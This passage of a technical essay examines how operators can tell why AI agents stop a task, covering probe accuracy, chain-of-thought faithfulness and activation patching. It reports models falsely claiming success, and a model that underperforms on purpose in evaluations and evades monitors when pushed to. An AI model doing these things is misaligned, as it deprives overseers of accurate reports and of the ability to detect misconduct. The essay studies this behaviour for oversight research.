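| Failure and success on the same task | 18 | 9, because the scores are tied |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard one | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

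The AUROC is 0.90, although the predictor can't tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. Within either task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5. In general,

A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

where A_pool is the AUROC over all pairs, A_within covers pairs from the same task, A_cross covers pairs from different tasks, and w is the share of pairs from the same task. In the Django example, w is 0.18. With hundreds of tasks it becomes tiny. In the Laguna-XS.2 runs on SWE-bench Verified, which the team took from Silva and colleagues, only about 0.07% of pairs came from the same task, so the usual AUROC contained almost no information about individual runs.

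Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained new probes on these recordings to predict the final outcome from the first one, three, five or ten turns. When they compared only runs of the same task, the average AUROC was 0.509 for the Qwen model and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. For Laguna-XS.2, their data rule out values of roughly 0.554 or more, but not a weak signal such as 0.53.

They also built a baseline from three numbers: the position in the text, its logarithm and the number of turns. On Laguna-XS.2, this baseline beat the best probe by 0.029 to 0.093 in ordinary AUROC, even though the probe could use 2,048 numbers. Within a task, the baseline scored only 0.502 to 0.503, where 0.5 is chance. The hidden states also revealed almost perfectly which repository the agent was working on, and this could help a probe estimate a task's difficulty.

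This casts some doubt on the figures from Silva and colleagues, because neither of their controls removes the effect of difficulty. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between difficulty and failure, and a probe can learn general signs of difficulty that carry over to new tasks. But Silva and colleagues mostly probed for the current state of the code, at any point in a run, whereas the later study tried to predict the outcome within the first ten turns. Predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour did better within a task when they had seen complete runs, scoring 0.656, so a probe just before the stop might also do better than an early one.

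This objection applies less to the phone results in *Claim Laundering*. Each decision point supplied both a successful and a failed state with the same goal and success statement, so detecting task difficulty would not have helped the probe tell the two apart.

### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An operator could read a sentence such as "everything passes, so this is done" as an explanation for the stop without using a probe, but the sentence may not describe what caused the model to stop.

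Some evidence suggests that written reasoning contributes to decisions. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed models that had to decide whether to intervene. The probes could decode the type of situation from the hidden states at once, but could decode the decision only late in the reasoning. If the model had decided before it began to write, the probes should have found the decision earlier. This too is a result about decoding, so it can't prove that the reasoning caused the decision.

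*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a causal test that copies hidden states from a chain of thought into a run in which the same model answered without reasoning. On average, this recovered the answer for 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Some states therefore carried enough information to change the answer, but most did not change it by themselves. A reader can't assume that any particular sentence in the reasoning was the one that mattered.

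A false statement in a model's history can also lead it to stop. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave a model the screens from before and after 200 failed phone actions and had it summarize each action. The model reported success in 39% of the summaries. When three decision models were given these false summaries, they declared the task complete in 77 to 94% of cases, compared with 26 to 48% when given accurate ones. In the parser run, the model's statement that "all 40 tests pass" was already in its history when it called the submit tool, so the statement may have helped cause the stop.

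Written reasoning has become less reliable evidence for OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks.

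OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But the system card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes another passage, in which OpenAI reports that the decrease also appears in its standard evaluations.

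Those evaluations measure whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour, not whether an agent's reasoning explains why it stopped in an ordinary case. An agent that relies on an old test result usually isn't concealing anything, so its reasoning may still be informative. But if a model can leave out incriminating facts, reasoning that expresses no doubt is weak evidence that the model had no sign of a problem. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

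Future designs could make this need more urgent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and can do more of their work before writing anything. The researchers Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about later models, whose reasoning steps people might not be able to follow at all.

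### Who can look inside the model

An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can record its hidden states, train probes and patch activations. With a hosted model, the operator normally receives only the output, so only the company that runs the model can use these methods. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues could measure how Jev, a hosted decision model, responded to false records, but couldn't probe it. They suggest that providers make intermediate states available to customers.

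Auditing a run after the event may require more than open weights. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could probe old runs because the recordings contained the exact tokens the model had received. They fed these tokens back into the same model and recalculated its hidden states. An operator who wants to keep this option would have to save the tokens and the exact model version with the log.

For the parser run, such an operator could prepare two histories that both contain the output "40 passed", one where the test ran before the last edit and one where it ran after. The operator could then copy the hidden state from the second history into the first, just before the model acts. If the model became more likely to submit, that state would contain something that affects the decision to stop. A probe that distinguished the two histories would prove little, since a short script can read the order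 of events from the text. None of the studies here has done the copying experiment for a coding agent's decision to stop.

The operator of a hosted agent can still change the agent's history and rerun it from there. This could show whether the old test result made the agent stop, but not what happened inside the model.
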